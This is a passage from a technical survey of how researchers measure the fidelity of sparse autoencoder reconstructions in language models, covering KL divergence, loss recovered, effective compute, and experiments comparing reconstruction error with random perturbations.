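If KL divergence were equal to the CE increase, dividing it by the unrecovered share of the loss would give the same number in every row: the CE increase, in nats, from replacing the activation with its average. The quotients range from 7.8 to 9.3. For Gemma-3 they stay between 6.7 and 9.2, even though the KL divergence varies from 0.25 to 4.5 nats. The choice of measure therefore rarely matters for comparisons like these. The measures do rank the crosscoder and SPARC differently on OLMo-2, but the two methods are close on both measures.

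KL divergence is still the better estimate when the test set is small, because the CE increase depends on which token comes next. For small shifts, this adds a random error with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ at each position. If the KL divergence is 0.01 nats, the standard deviation is 0.14 nats, and averaging over 1,000 independent positions leaves a standard error of nearly half the true value. Over the two million tokens that McDougall and colleagues used, the error is negligible.

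### What KL divergence leaves out

KL divergence increases very little when a very unlikely token becomes more likely but stays rare. Suppose substitution raises a token's probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand and lowers all the others in proportion. The token is now a hundred times as likely, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0001 nats. If this happened at every position, the token would appear about 100,000 times in every billion tokens the model wrote, up from 1,000. The CE increase would also be about 0.0001 nats if the token's true rate in the text were one in a million.

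Averaging can hide large shifts as well as small ones. Suppose one position in 10,000 starts a reply to a dangerous request, and substitution lowers the probability of a refusal there from 0.99 to 0.01. The KL divergence at that position is about 4.5 nats, but it adds only 0.00045 nats to the average. *SharedSAE* lists a version of this problem as a limitation, because its corpus averages give little weight to behaviour on rare tokens. Reporting the largest shifts alongside the average would help if the test text includes some dangerous requests.

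Reversing the divergence changes which errors weigh most. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$ takes its average over the tokens that the model would produce after substitution, where the usual version takes it over the tokens that the original model would produce. Suppose a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.1:

- with the original distribution first, the divergence is about 0.10 nats;
- with the original distribution second, it is about 0.60 nats.

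If the probability falls from 0.1 to 0.0001 instead, the two values are swapped. The usual direction therefore penalises changes more when the model has stopped producing a token, and the reverse does so when the model has started to produce one. Someone who worries that a reconstruction will make the model do strange new things should prefer the reverse, which Braun and colleagues used.

The direction of the KL divergence matters much less for modest shifts. In the example above, the divergence for the cut is 0.069 nats in one direction and 0.066 in the other, and for the swap it is 0.45 in both. But only the usual direction appears in the equation relating KL divergence to the CE increase.

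People who fine-tune language models also have to choose a direction for the KL divergence. *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) describes Direct Preference Optimization, a popular method for training on human preferences, as minimising the reverse divergence from the original model, while a later variant uses the forward one. The paper also complains about the resources needed to compute the divergence. Gemma's vocabulary has more than 250,000 tokens, so the probabilities for a single text of 1,024 tokens fill a table with about 262 million entries. This is less of a problem for testing an SAE than for training a model, because the runs with and without the SAE both compute every logit anyway, and the researcher only has to keep the two sets long enough to compare them.

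### Ninety-one per cent of what?

Loss recovered is a very lenient measure, as one commenter explained with round numbers. Suppose a model has a loss of 2 nats, which rises to 3 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation and to 13 when zeros replace it instead. The SAE avoids 10 of the 11 nats of damage, so it scores 91%. But the geometric mean probability of the correct token has fallen from about 14% to 5%, and most people would call the model badly damaged.

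The score is high because the zero baseline is so bad. Deleting the residual stream halfway through a model removes everything the model has computed about the text up to that point, which can leave predictions no better than a uniform guess. Gao and colleagues likewise note that a reconstruction can explain the model's behaviour very poorly and still get a high score.

Other baselines give very different percentages for the same damage. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log from February 2026, divides the CE increase by the original loss instead of by the increase caused by deletion. By that definition, the SAE that recovered 91% scores 50%. The log includes a warning against comparing its scores with those from other papers.

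Even with a fixed definition, deletion raises the loss by different amounts in different models and layers. A reconstruction that raises the loss by 0.1 nats scores 99.4% where deletion raises it by 17 nats, as in the Gemma-7B example, and 98.6% where deletion raises it by 7. Readers can convert the score back to nats only if they know the original loss and the loss after deletion, and papers often don't report both.

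The loss-recovered percentage also makes large differences between good SAEs look small. In *SharedSAE*, the shared dictionary recovers 95.8% of the loss on Qwen3 and the ordinary SAE recovers 97.4%, a difference of 1.6 points. But the shared dictionary leaves about 60% more of the loss unrecovered, and its KL divergence is 0.309 nats, compared with 0.186 for the ordinary SAE.

### Converting loss into training compute

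Gao and colleagues suggest measuring the damage in pretraining compute instead. Loss falls regularly enough as training compute increases that researchers can fit a curve to the relation. They can then measure the model's loss after substituting the reconstruction and use the curve to estimate how much compute would train a model with the same loss. Effective compute is that amount as a share of the compute used to train the original model.

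*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports both loss recovered and the equivalent pretraining compute for an SAE with 16 million features. When the SAE was substituted into GPT-4, loss recovered was 98.2%, but the resulting loss was what would be expected from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The paper gives the 98.2% figure in a footnote, "for completeness".

A simplified curve shows how both numbers can be true. Suppose the loss is proportional to $C^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is the training compute. If the original loss is $L$, then

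$$\text{effective compute} = \left(\frac{L}{L + \Delta\mathrm{CE}}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

Scaling exponents for language models are small, so the power $1/\alpha$ is large. Taking $\alpha = 0.05$ for illustration, and the commenter's losses of 2 nats originally and 13 after deletion, gives the following values:

| CE increase (nats) | Loss recovered | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 99.8% | 82% |
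| 0.10 | 99.1% | 38% |
| 0.24 | 97.8% | 10% |
| 1.00 | 90.9% | 0.03% |

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, used the GPT-4 result to argue that every SAE he knew of was very bad at reconstructing activations. He estimated that inserting a single state-of-the-art SAE at one layer usually makes a model predict no better than a model trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Tracing a computation through several layers would require several SAEs, which could make the predictions even worse. The 10% for GPT-4 was the best score he had found, and he would have been surprised to see 50% for any reasonably capable model.

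Bushnaq thought that many people outside the field hadn't realised this, because papers report losses on a linear scale. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 nats is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. With the exponent above, the first is equivalent to training with about 0.3% of the compute, and the second with about 12%. He added that an SAE might capture only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, and still raise the loss by only a fraction of a nat.

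The replies mostly accepted the numbers but disagreed about what they meant. One researcher strongly supported effective compute and called loss recovered misleading, but wanted a second measure of how well people can explain individual features. Another pointed out that the right scaling curve is hard to find, and preferred to report the plain increase in cross-entropy. This researcher also guessed that SAEs could be useful despite a large loss of effective compute, and thought nobody really knew how to evaluate them.

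The compute estimate depends heavily on the curve. If one nat of the original loss in the table is irreducible (no model could remove it) and the exponent stays the same, an increase of 0.10 nats corresponds to 15% of the original compute instead of 38%. OpenAI could fit a curve because it had a series of smaller models with the same design as GPT-4. Researchers studying someone else's model usually have to use a curve from models trained on different data, so their estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

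On the simplified curve, a model trained with a tenth of the compute has a loss only 12% higher, since most of the compute goes on small improvements. "10% of the compute" therefore doesn't mean that the SAE has lost 90% of what the model can do. Nor does GPT-4 with an SAE inserted behave like a smaller GPT-4 with the same average loss, since the two could fail on completely different texts. Effective compute is only a conversion of the CE increase, so it would stay at 100% for both the swap that moved KL divergence by 0.45 nats on one text and the one that replaced Sydney with Melbourne. It measures the damage to prediction better than loss recovered does, but it adds no information about whether a change is behaviour or noise.

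When someone suggested KL divergence as an alternative, Bushnaq doubted that it would solve the problem of scale. He thought that destroying 95% of the circuits in both GPT-2 and GPT-4 might change GPT-2's output a lot but not GPT-4's, because GPT-4's remaining 5% could still get most of the common tokens roughly right. The same KL divergence would then mean far more internal damage in the stronger model.

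This is a thought experiment, and nobody in the discussion had measurements. Another researcher saw no important difference between KL divergence and the CE increase for this purpose, which fits the derivation above, since a shift in nats that is hard to compare between models is hard to compare on either measure. If Bushnaq is right, an SAE for GPT-2 and an SAE for GPT-4 could both raise the loss by 0.1 nats and still explain very different shares of their models.

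### Predicting the output shift from squared error

Computing any of these measures requires running the rest of the model, while the standard training loss contains only squared error. Gao and colleagues found that squared error sometimes predicts the output shift. When they fixed the number of active features and varied only the size of the SAE, squared error had a clean power-law relation with both KL divergence and the CE increase, so a given percentage reduction in squared error went with a fixed percentage reduction in the output shift.

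The relation between squared error and loss depends on what else the researchers change. At the same squared error, TopK SAEs raised GPT-2 small's loss less than SAEs with other activation functions did. The trend also did not hold when Gao and colleagues changed the number of active features after training.

A standard approximation explains why. Let $g_v$ be the gradient of $\ln p(v)$ with respect to the activation, which is a vector pointing in the direction that raises the log-probability of token $v$ fastest. For a small reconstruction error $e$,

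$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v p(v)\,(g_v \cdot e)^2.$$

Squared error is $e \cdot e$, which weights all directions equally. The formula for KL divergence counts only the part of the error that lies along some $g_v$. Suppose the weighted sum is 20 times the squared error for errors in one direction and 0.002 times the squared error for errors in another. An error with a squared length of 0.01 in the first direction then causes a KL divergence of 0.1 nats, a hundred times the 0.001 nats caused by an error with a squared length of 1 in the second.

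If two SAEs spread their errors over the directions in the same way, the one with the smaller squared error will also have the smaller KL divergence. SAEs that differ only in size plausibly spread their errors this way. A different activation function or number of active features could change which directions the SAE reconstructs badly, and then the SAE with the smaller squared error might have the larger KL divergence.

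The newer counterexamples fit this explanation. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream and on the attention and MLP outputs that each layer adds to it. The unexplained share of the variance was roughly the same in all three places, but the CE increase was consistently higher for the residual stream. This is expected, since replacing one of those outputs leaves the rest of the residual stream intact.

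Delisle and Tan tested the effect of the direction that dominates the variance in many models. For the 50 features whose removal raised the loss most, they removed only the part of each feature outside the dominant direction. In four models where that direction carried at least 93% of the variance, this caused 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole feature. They then took the dominant direction out before training SAEs and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. With the same number of active features, these SAEs damaged the model up to 44% less.

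Comparing the share of explained variance between models is riskier still. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* describes TopK SAEs with eight active features at the middle layer of two Pythia models:

| Model | Variance explained | Squared error per token | Rise in loss after substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 81% | 44 | 66% |
| Pythia-410M | 96% | 161 | 76.5% |

The larger model's SAE scores much higher on explained variance because that model's activations have about 18 times as much variance. The SAE has nearly four times the squared error and does slightly more damage. The same pattern held at all six sparsity levels, with the largest gap at eight features.

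This doesn't show that SAEs get worse as models grow. The difference in loss was small compared with the uncertainty, and each SAE had trained on only 10 million tokens, which left many of its features unused. With SAEs that had 32 active features and trained on 100 million tokens, the rise in loss fell from 27% to 10% for the smaller model and from 29% to 8% for the larger one, so loss now rose less for the larger model. But the short training runs strengthen the point about explained variance, because an SAE that needed much more training already explained 96% of the variance, and its shortfall was visible only when its reconstructions replaced the model's activations.

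### Figures for recent SAEs

SAE releases from 2025 and 2026 still don't report a common measure of fidelity. McDougall and colleagues, whose Gemma Scope 2 is among the largest, report the CE increase and the fraction of variance unexplained. They plot both against sparsity instead of giving each SAE a single score, and write that there is no consensus on how to measure SAE quality reliably. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which covers two Qwen3 models, treats the CE increase as the main measure and explained variance as secondary, because explained variance doesn't measure how the errors affect the model's predictions.

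Papers that report loss recovered give high scores. In *SharedSAE*, ordinary SAEs recover 93.7% to 97.4% across four models, with KL divergences of 0.19 to 0.40 nats. These scores use the average activation as the baseline, which is usually stricter than using zeros. The KL divergence of 0.40 nats is an average over the whole test set, and it is nearly as large as the divergence caused by the swap in the four-token example.

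*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an even higher score and shows how little it can mean. For one kind of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, training on 5 million tokens recovered 99.5% of the loss, and training on 500 million recovered 99.7%. The extra data removed roughly 40% of the remaining damage, cutting the unrecovered share from 0.5% to 0.3%, but the score rose by only 0.2 percentage points. These SAEs also had between 1,700 and 2,000 features active at a time, for a model whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. Near-perfect reconstruction is easy with that many features, and nobody could read through them all for every token.

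*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, covers seven Qwen models with 14 groups of SAEs, but its section on training gives no figures for loss, KL divergence or loss recovered. Most of the paper is about uses for the features, such as detecting toxic text and stopping a model from switching to Chinese partway through an English answer. That focus is consistent with judging SAEs by their usefulness, but anyone who wants to put the reconstructions back into the model has to measure the damage themselves.

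They would also have to decide which activations to replace. The Qwen Team trained its SAEs without activations that had extremely large norms, many of which occur at the first token of a text. Delisle and Tan tried several cut-offs for these outliers, each of which removed about 0.8% of the activations. With the outliers included, the share of variance left unexplained was typically about 99 times as large outside the dominant direction as it was overall. Without them, the two shares were almost equal. The ratio for Gemma Scope 2 was about 2. Evaluations of the same SAE could therefore give very different impressions depending on whether they skip the outliers or replace them, so anyone reporting a fidelity figure for these SAEs needs to say which tokens it covers.

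## Experiments that compare reconstruction error with random error

Almost any change to an activation shifts the model's output somewhat, so it is hard to tell whether a KL divergence of, say, 0.2 nats is large for an SAE. One way to judge is to replace the activation with a random vector that is as far from it as the SAE's reconstruction is, then compare the two KL divergences. If an SAE leaves out only noise, its errors might be expected to change the output about as much as random ones. Wes Gurnee ran this comparison in March 2024 and reported it in the post that started the argument about KL divergence and loss.

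### A random vector at the same distance

Gurnee used SAEs that Joseph Bloom, another interpretability researcher, had trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, with 32 features for each of its 768 dimensions. The test text was about two million tokens long, in 16,000 sequences of 128. For every activation $x$ with reconstruction $\hat{x}$, Gurnee drew a random vector $x_\epsilon$ such that

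$$\lVert x_\epsilon - x \rVert_2 = \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_2 = \epsilon,$$

with every direction equally likely. He then ran the model once with the reconstructions in place and once with the random vectors, one layer at a time, and compared both outputs with the original. The two replacements have exactly the same squared error, so the SAE's training loss would rate them as equally good.

In the residual stream, the reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random vectors, depending on the layer, and raised the loss by about two to four times as much. Gurnee plotted the KL divergences for all tokens and found that the whole distribution had shifted upwards, so the higher averages were not due to just a few extreme tokens.

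The sparsity penalty makes reconstructions too short, so Gurnee tested whether this shrinkage caused the increase in KL divergence. Changing each original activation's length to match its reconstruction's, while keeping its direction, produced almost no KL divergence. Stretching the reconstructions back to their proper length made the KL divergence slightly higher. The harm therefore came from the direction of the reconstructions, which is plausible for GPT-2 because it rescales activations to a standard size before each layer uses them.

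Another possibility was that the errors add up across a text. If an SAE misses something about a whole passage, it will make similar errors at many positions, and these could accumulate when later layers combine information from those positions. Independent random errors would partly cancel. So Gurnee replaced only the activation at token 32 and measured the effect there and on the next 16 tokens, averaging over 16,000 texts. All the shifts were smaller, but at token 32 the reconstruction still caused more than twice the KL divergence of the random vector. The same was true at token 33, except when he replaced the activation at layer 11, so accumulation across positions can't be the main reason for the gap.

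A single random vector might also be unusually harmless, so for individual tokens at position 48, Gurnee compared the reconstruction with 500 random vectors at the same distance from the layer 6 activation. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random vector, but many others did far more than variation among random vectors would explain. An SAE that does twice as much damage as random error on average may therefore be no worse than random error on one token and much worse on another.

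It isn't clear what the bad cases have in common. Some of the tokens with the largest average gaps looked rare, and a commenter suggested that the model might not have learned much about them. But Gurnee found roughly zero correlation between a token's frequency and its gap. An average over five occurrences is very noisy, so rare tokens will tend to fill both ends of a ranking by average gap. The gap at other layers was the best predictor he found, which suggests that some positions are difficult for SAEs throughout the model. The gap also varied widely between occurrences of the same token, so the surrounding text seems to matter more than the token itself.

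For SAEs that other researchers had trained on GPT-2's attention head outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7, and more of the difference came from changes in length. Gurnee expected a smaller effect there, because replacing one layer's output leaves the rest of the residual stream intact.

A commenter described a similar test on the first two layers of GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M, matching the angle between the vectors instead of the distance. Random changes to the output of GPT-2's first attention layer had a very large effect, though the commenter thought this layer was an outlier. The ratio of SAE damage to random damage therefore depends on how robust the layer is as well as how good the SAE is.

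### Why reconstruction errors could do more harm

Gurnee called the errors pathological but wasn't sure what caused them, and one of his hypotheses was that the baseline was unfair. The small-error approximation from the previous section makes this objection precise. For an error of length $\epsilon$ in a direction $u$, the KL divergence is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2 s(u)$, where $s(u)$ is the sensitivity of the output to changes in that direction. The SAE's error and the random error have the same $\epsilon$, so the ratio Gurnee measured is roughly the sensitivity along the SAE's error divided by the average sensitivity over all directions.

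That average will be low if most directions hardly affect the output. Gurnee's example was a space with 1,000 dimensions, where activations use only 500 and the rest have little effect on later layers. A random error puts half of its squared length, on average, into the unused dimensions. A reconstruction error causes about twice the KL divergence because the activation and the SAE's features, and therefore the error, all lie within the 500 used dimensions. In this simple model, ratios of 2.2 to 4.5 would require GPT-2's later layers to be sensitive to only about 350 to 170 of the 768 dimensions. If this explanation is right, the gap isn't evidence of a fault in the SAE, and it should mostly close when the random errors vary in the same directions as real activations.

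Gurnee also suggested that SAEs might omit whole features. GPT-2 small uses about 20 dimensions to record a token's position in the text, so an SAE would need about 20 active features just to represent position accurately. A passage set in Central Park might also activate features for the park, the city, the state and the country all at once, and an SAE limited to a few active features per token would have to leave some out. If SAEs do omit features, their errors should contain features that another SAE could learn, and allowing more active features should reduce the damage.

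A commenter argued that the result could even be a good sign. On this view, later layers read an activation by taking its dot product with many directions. Because of superposition, these readings always contain some interference, so the model must be able to discard small values. In 768 dimensions, a random error of length $\epsilon$ typically changes the reading in any one direction by about $\epsilon/\sqrt{768}$, or 4% of $\epsilon$. The model could discard nearly all of it as interference. An error along a single feature direction changes that feature's reading by the full $\epsilon$, which is much more likely to alter the computation.

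An SAE that found exactly the right features but estimated their strengths slightly wrong would therefore do more damage than random noise. The commenter proposed testing this by slightly changing the strengths of an SAE's active features, without changing how many are active, and checking whether this does more harm than a random change of the same length.

Gurnee liked the argument but thought it couldn't fully explain the results. If it did, reconstructions would consistently do more damage than the 500 random vectors, and the random vectors would all have similar effects. In his plots, many reconstructions did not stand out from the random vectors.

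Reconstruction errors would be worse than Gurnee's random errors under all three explanations, so his main result can't decide between them. But the explanations have different implications for what an SAE should preserve. If random directions are unusually harmless, the result gives little reason to distrust the SAE. If the SAE omits features, the extra KL divergence measures behaviour it has failed to explain. If the error consists of small mistakes in the strengths of correct features, a researcher could still use those features, even though substituting the reconstruction damages the model.

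### Plateaus around real activations

Testing whether models discard small amounts of interference does not require an SAE. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, reasoned that if GPT-2 small corrects small errors, moving slightly away from a real activation should have little effect on the output. Using 10-token texts, they rotated the last token's activation, early in the model, in random directions by gradually larger angles. The KL divergence from the original output barely changed until about 40 degrees, then rose sharply. They call the flat part an activation plateau.

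For comparison, Heimersheim and Mendel started from artificial activations, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance (how much the activations vary in each direction) as the real ones. The artificial activations had no plateau, and the output began to change immediately. This fits error correction, although they acknowledge a less interesting explanation, that GPT-2 behaves strangely on activations it would never produce.

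Plateaus seem to occur in larger versions of GPT-2 as well as the smallest. In October 2025, researchers found them in GPT-2 Large by gradually changing the activation for one final word into the activation for another. The output stayed close to the original for a while and then switched quickly. Each additional layer made the plateaus flatter and the switch more abrupt. Holding the attention layers' outputs fixed made little difference, but holding the MLP layers' outputs fixed removed the plateaus, so the MLPs appear to produce them. Some pairs of texts showed no clear plateau. *Characterizing stable regions* (2024) connects plateaus to meaning. It contrasts these stable regions with the much smaller regions in which a network computes a single linear function, which do not correspond to differences in meaning.

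Plateaus suggest that the model's next few layers erase some reconstruction errors. An SAE doesn't need to reproduce variation that those layers erase. But we can't tell from an error's length alone whether it stays on the plateau, because the plateau is wider in some directions than in others.

Heimersheim and Mendel also measured this by moving a real activation towards either another real activation or an artificial one. The output changed sooner on the way to the real one, which they took as evidence that the model is more sensitive to directions made of genuine features. The model was far less sensitive to random directions like Gurnee's, where all directions are equally likely, than to directions towards real or artificial activations. By September 2024, Heimersheim was less confident in the comparison between real and artificial targets because he and Daniel Lee had found a problem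 with it.

### More realistic random errors

The problem is that moving towards another activation also means moving away from the original. If $x$ moves a fraction $t$ of the way to a target $x'$, it becomes

$$x + t(x' - x) = (1-t)\,x + t\,x'.$$

This weakens every feature of the original activation, whatever the target. Anthropic's Jack Lindsey had already found that deleting an SAE feature affects a model much more than doubling it. Reconstruction errors don't necessarily delete the original activation, so a direction that does is a poor baseline for them.

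Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, removed the original activation from the direction. They took two unrelated activations, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and moved $x$ along the difference between them:

$$x_{\mathrm{mix}} = x + \epsilon\,\frac{x_1 - x_2}{\lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert_2}.$$

If each activation is a constant plus a weighted sum of feature directions, subtracting one activation from another cancels the constant and leaves a mixture of features. One improved baseline uses differences between pairs of real activations, and another uses differences between pairs of artificial activations with the same covariance as real ones. Neither is perfectly realistic, because some features in these mixtures have negative weights, which may have no meaning in the model.

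They then repeated Gurnee's comparison on GPT-2 small with the same SAEs and the same amount of text. As he had found, reconstructions did much more damage than random vectors with all directions equally likely. But most of the gap disappeared with the new baselines. At layer 6, SAEs with different numbers of active features all caused nearly the same KL divergence as the artificial mixtures. At other layers the match was less close, and the reconstructions were sometimes worse than the mixtures and sometimes better. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* describes the effect as disappearing under the new baseline, which is fair for layer 6 but slightly overstated for the model as a whole.

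The result supports the view that Gurnee's random directions were unusually harmless. It also counts against the more flattering explanation, that reconstruction errors do extra damage because they lie along individual features. The artificial activations came from a smooth normal distribution, so their differences had the right overall covariance but would not be expected to line up with a small number of features. They still did almost as much damage as the differences between real activations, so matching the covariance was enough to remove most of the gap, at least in GPT-2 small.

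Lee and Heimersheim compared the reconstructions with a more harmful perturbation, which moves an activation by the same distance towards a mixture of unrelated features. This didn't lower the reconstructions' KL divergence, and an SAE should do better than match such a perturbation. The comparison shows that the errors aren't uniquely bad, but leaves open whether they are acceptable.

It also leaves the poor match at some layers unexplained. In his longer write-up, Lee suggests that the baseline, the SAEs or something unusual about those layers could be responsible. Omitted features could explain the difference wherever reconstructions do more damage than the mixtures. Lee and Heimersheim compared averages, so their result doesn't explain why some reconstructions in Gurnee's experiments did extraordinary damage while others did little.

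Lee and Heimersheim also moved activations along the directions of individual SAE features that weren't active in the text. Every kind of SAE they tested had features that affected the output more than Gurnee's random directions, as we would expect from the commenter's argument. Some had larger effects than the artificial mixtures, and some had smaller ones. Features from SAEs with fewer active features had larger effects, but Lee warns that this might be because they are closer to the directions in which activations vary most.

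### Whether combinations of SAE features behave like real activations

If SAE features are the parts from which a model builds its activations, it should be possible to assemble new activations from them. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, tested this on GPT-2 small. For each real activation, they replaced its active SAE features with others that fire about as often and kept the same strengths. A more careful version also kept the similarity between each feature's direction and that of the strongest feature. They then moved real activations towards these targets and recorded how far they had to go before the final layer changed most sharply. Converting their steps into distances gives these averages:

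| Target | Distance at the sharpest change |
|---|---|
| Real activation | 20.6 |
| SAE features with matched similarities | 21.7 |
| SAE features matched only by frequency | 24.8 |
| Artificial activation with the right covariance | 26.2 |

Moving an activation towards a loose collection of SAE features was only slightly more disruptive than moving it towards an artificial activation. Preserving the relations between the features made the effect much more realistic. Part of this pattern may arise because all of these movements also weaken the original activation, the problem that Lee and Heimersheim identified.

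When Giglemiani and colleagues used the synthetic activations as starting points, these no longer resembled real activations. Real activations had flatter plateaus around them than either kind of synthetic activation. Ordinary reconstruction error contributed very little to this difference. An SAE could therefore reconstruct real activations fairly well while its list of features left out how those features fit together. Neither a low reconstruction error nor a low KL divergence on ordinary text would reveal the omission.

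In March 2026, researchers perturbed three newer models, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B, along directions they made without an SAE. They made each direction by subtracting the average activation for one kind of text from the average for another, using pairs such as English and Mandarin, or Python and Haskell. Changing the models' later activations took much larger perturbations along SAE features or random directions than along these difference directions. In a related experiment on six models, difference directions also had stronger effects than mixtures of them.

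This evidence again supports the idea that models respond specially to individual features, which the GPT-2 results had weakened. But it is less encouraging for SAEs, because their features didn't behave like the sensitive directions. Both experiments measured responses to directions that researchers chose, and neither repeated Gurnee's comparison with reconstruction errors. The claim that most of the gap disappears when the random errors are realistic still seems to rest on results from GPT-2 small, a model from 2019.

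### Linear and nonlinear error

Comparing SAE errors with random vectors shows how harmful the errors are, but gives only indirect evidence about what they contain. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, by Joshua Engels, Logan Smith and Max Tegmark, examines the errors themselves on larger models. The "dark matter" is whatever an SAE leaves unexplained. Engels and colleagues used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted their predictors on 150,000 of about 247,000 activations and tested them on the rest.

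Their basic test is to predict the error $e$ from the activation with a matrix $B$. This divides the error into two parts:

$$e = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{(e - Bx)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}.$$

The headline figure is about half the error vector, but the linear part's share of the error's variance ranged from 15% to 72% across the SAEs tested. The share was lower for larger SAEs and for those with more active features. The error's squared length was easier to predict. A single weighted sum of the activation's entries explained 70% to 95% of its variance, although it worked much less well in the first and last few layers. The activation predicted the length much better than token identity or the model's loss did, except in the first few layers, where token identity did better.

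A missing feature would produce linear error. Suppose the model represents breakfast scenes along a unit vector $d$ that is perpendicular to its other feature directions, and the SAE has no feature for them. The SAE's reconstruction of an activation $x$ then always leaves out $(d\cdot x)\,d$, a linear function of $x$. Shrinkage would also produce linear error, but that error would point along the activation. Engels and colleagues found that the predicted error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation, so shrinkage can't explain all of it.

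Nonlinear error can arise even when the SAE has the right feature. For example, an SAE that sets every strength below 1 to zero drops a feature with strength 0.9 but fully reconstructs it at 1.1, so the error is not a linear function of the feature's strength. Error like this would be consistent with the proposal by Engels and colleagues that SAEs introduce some error themselves.

If they're right, training a larger SAE should reduce the linear error and leave the nonlinear error mostly unchanged. They found roughly this in the middle layers of the Gemma models, where the nonlinear error stayed about the same at a fixed number of active features while the total error fell. In other layers, the nonlinear error fell slightly. They also extrapolate that some linear error would remain even in extremely large SAEs.

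Another test of the difference between linear and nonlinear error uses squared length. If a vector is a sum of nearly perpendicular features, its squared length is close to the sum of the squared feature strengths. If each feature also has about the same strength every time it appears, that sum is close to a linear function of the activation and should be easy to predict from it. The squared length of the original activations was almost perfectly predictable. Across 329 SAEs, the squared length of the nonlinear error was noticeably less predictable than that of the linear error.

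Training new SAEs on each part gave a smaller difference. For one Gemma 2 9B SAE, whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size, the new SAEs left 54% of the variance unexplained in the linear error and 59% in the nonlinear error. A language model then wrote descriptions of 1,000 features from each new SAE and used them to predict where the features would be active. It did about five percentage points better for the linear error. Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are small and come from one original SAE. Neither part was close to fully explained, so these results don't strongly support treating the linear error as missing features and the nonlinear error as noise.

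The effect on loss is further evidence against the view that nonlinear error is noise the model ignores. Engels and colleagues substituted the reconstruction with one part of the error added back, and measured how much of the increase in loss this removed. Each part removed roughly the share that its size would predict, with perhaps slightly more for linear error. If the model ignored nonlinear error, adding it back would not have reduced the loss.

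Nonlinear error therefore affects the model's predictions, but it may not contain anything the model was using. Adding the error back lowers the loss whether it restores a feature the SAE omitted or removes a mistake the SAE introduced. The test can't distinguish these cases, and a better dictionary could explain only the omitted features.

Engels and colleagues tried to reduce the nonlinear error with a slower and more accurate method of choosing feature strengths. This lowered the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error, so the encoder's rough approximations don't seem to be the main cause of that error. SAE reconstructions of earlier parts of the model were more informative, each predicting between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error. The reconstruction from the same layer predicted 50%, but that figure is inflated because the nonlinear error is partly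 calculated from that reconstruction.

### Systematic errors that nobody needs to explain

An SAE's errors can be perfectly predictable and have no effect on the model's output, because predictability shows only that the SAE fails consistently. Suppose 100 of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions contained variation that no later layer used. If the variation were spread evenly over all 100, an SAE with a few dozen active features would be unlikely to reproduce it. A linear function could predict this error exactly, because the error would always be the part of the activation in those 100 dimensions, but the KL divergence would still be zero.

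Systematic errors that change the output may not be important. An SAE that always dropped the model's accidental preference for coffee over cocoa would make the same error whenever hot drinks came up. The error would be easy to predict from the activation, and it would cause more KL divergence than an equally large random error in a direction the model didn't use. But it is the kind of noise the Redwood researchers wanted to ignore.

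It is unlikely that all the damage is of this kind, because dropping such preferences wouldn't raise the average loss, and the reconstructions in Gurnee's experiment raised it much more than his random vectors did. Engels and colleagues also measured an increase in loss. At least some SAE errors therefore make the model worse at predicting real text, whether the SAE has omitted something useful or added something harmful.

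An error that has little effect on loss can still be important. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compares changes in the direction of an activation with changes in its length in Pythia models of 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For small changes of equal size, changing the direction raised the loss up to 42.9 times as much as changing the length. But changing the length did more damage to subject–verb agreement. The pattern held within the Pythia family and differed in other architectures, so it may not apply to GPT-2. Gurnee found that shortening GPT-2's activations to the length of the SAE's reconstructions had almost no effect on average KL divergence. Someone studying subject–verb agreement would still need to check whether the shorter activations affected it.

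## Proposed tests for telling behaviour from noise

To use an acceptable level of KL divergence, researchers need a way to decide which shifts are noise. They have suggested several tests and applied two of them to SAEs. Nearly every SAE evaluation measures whether the correct token becomes less likely, and studies in 2025 and 2026 compared SAEs with random controls. The other three proposals are to replace the unexplained part with noise, to fix a level of precision in advance, and to compare the shift with differences between retrained or compressed copies of the model. These come from work on small transformers and whole language models, and have only been proposed for SAE reconstructions.

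### Whether the correct token becomes less likely

The commenter on Gurnee's post was confident that an SAE had missed something when substituting its reconstruction made the correct token much less likely. As a test, this would count a shift as behaviour if it lowers the correct token's probability and as noise otherwise. The average drop in the correct token's log probability over a corpus is the CE increase.

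The test gives false alarms when applied to one position at a time. If substituting the reconstruction reversed the model's accidental preference for coffee over cocoa, every text that continues with coffee would look like missed behaviour. Averaging over texts removes these false alarms, but it can also cancel out changes that matter.

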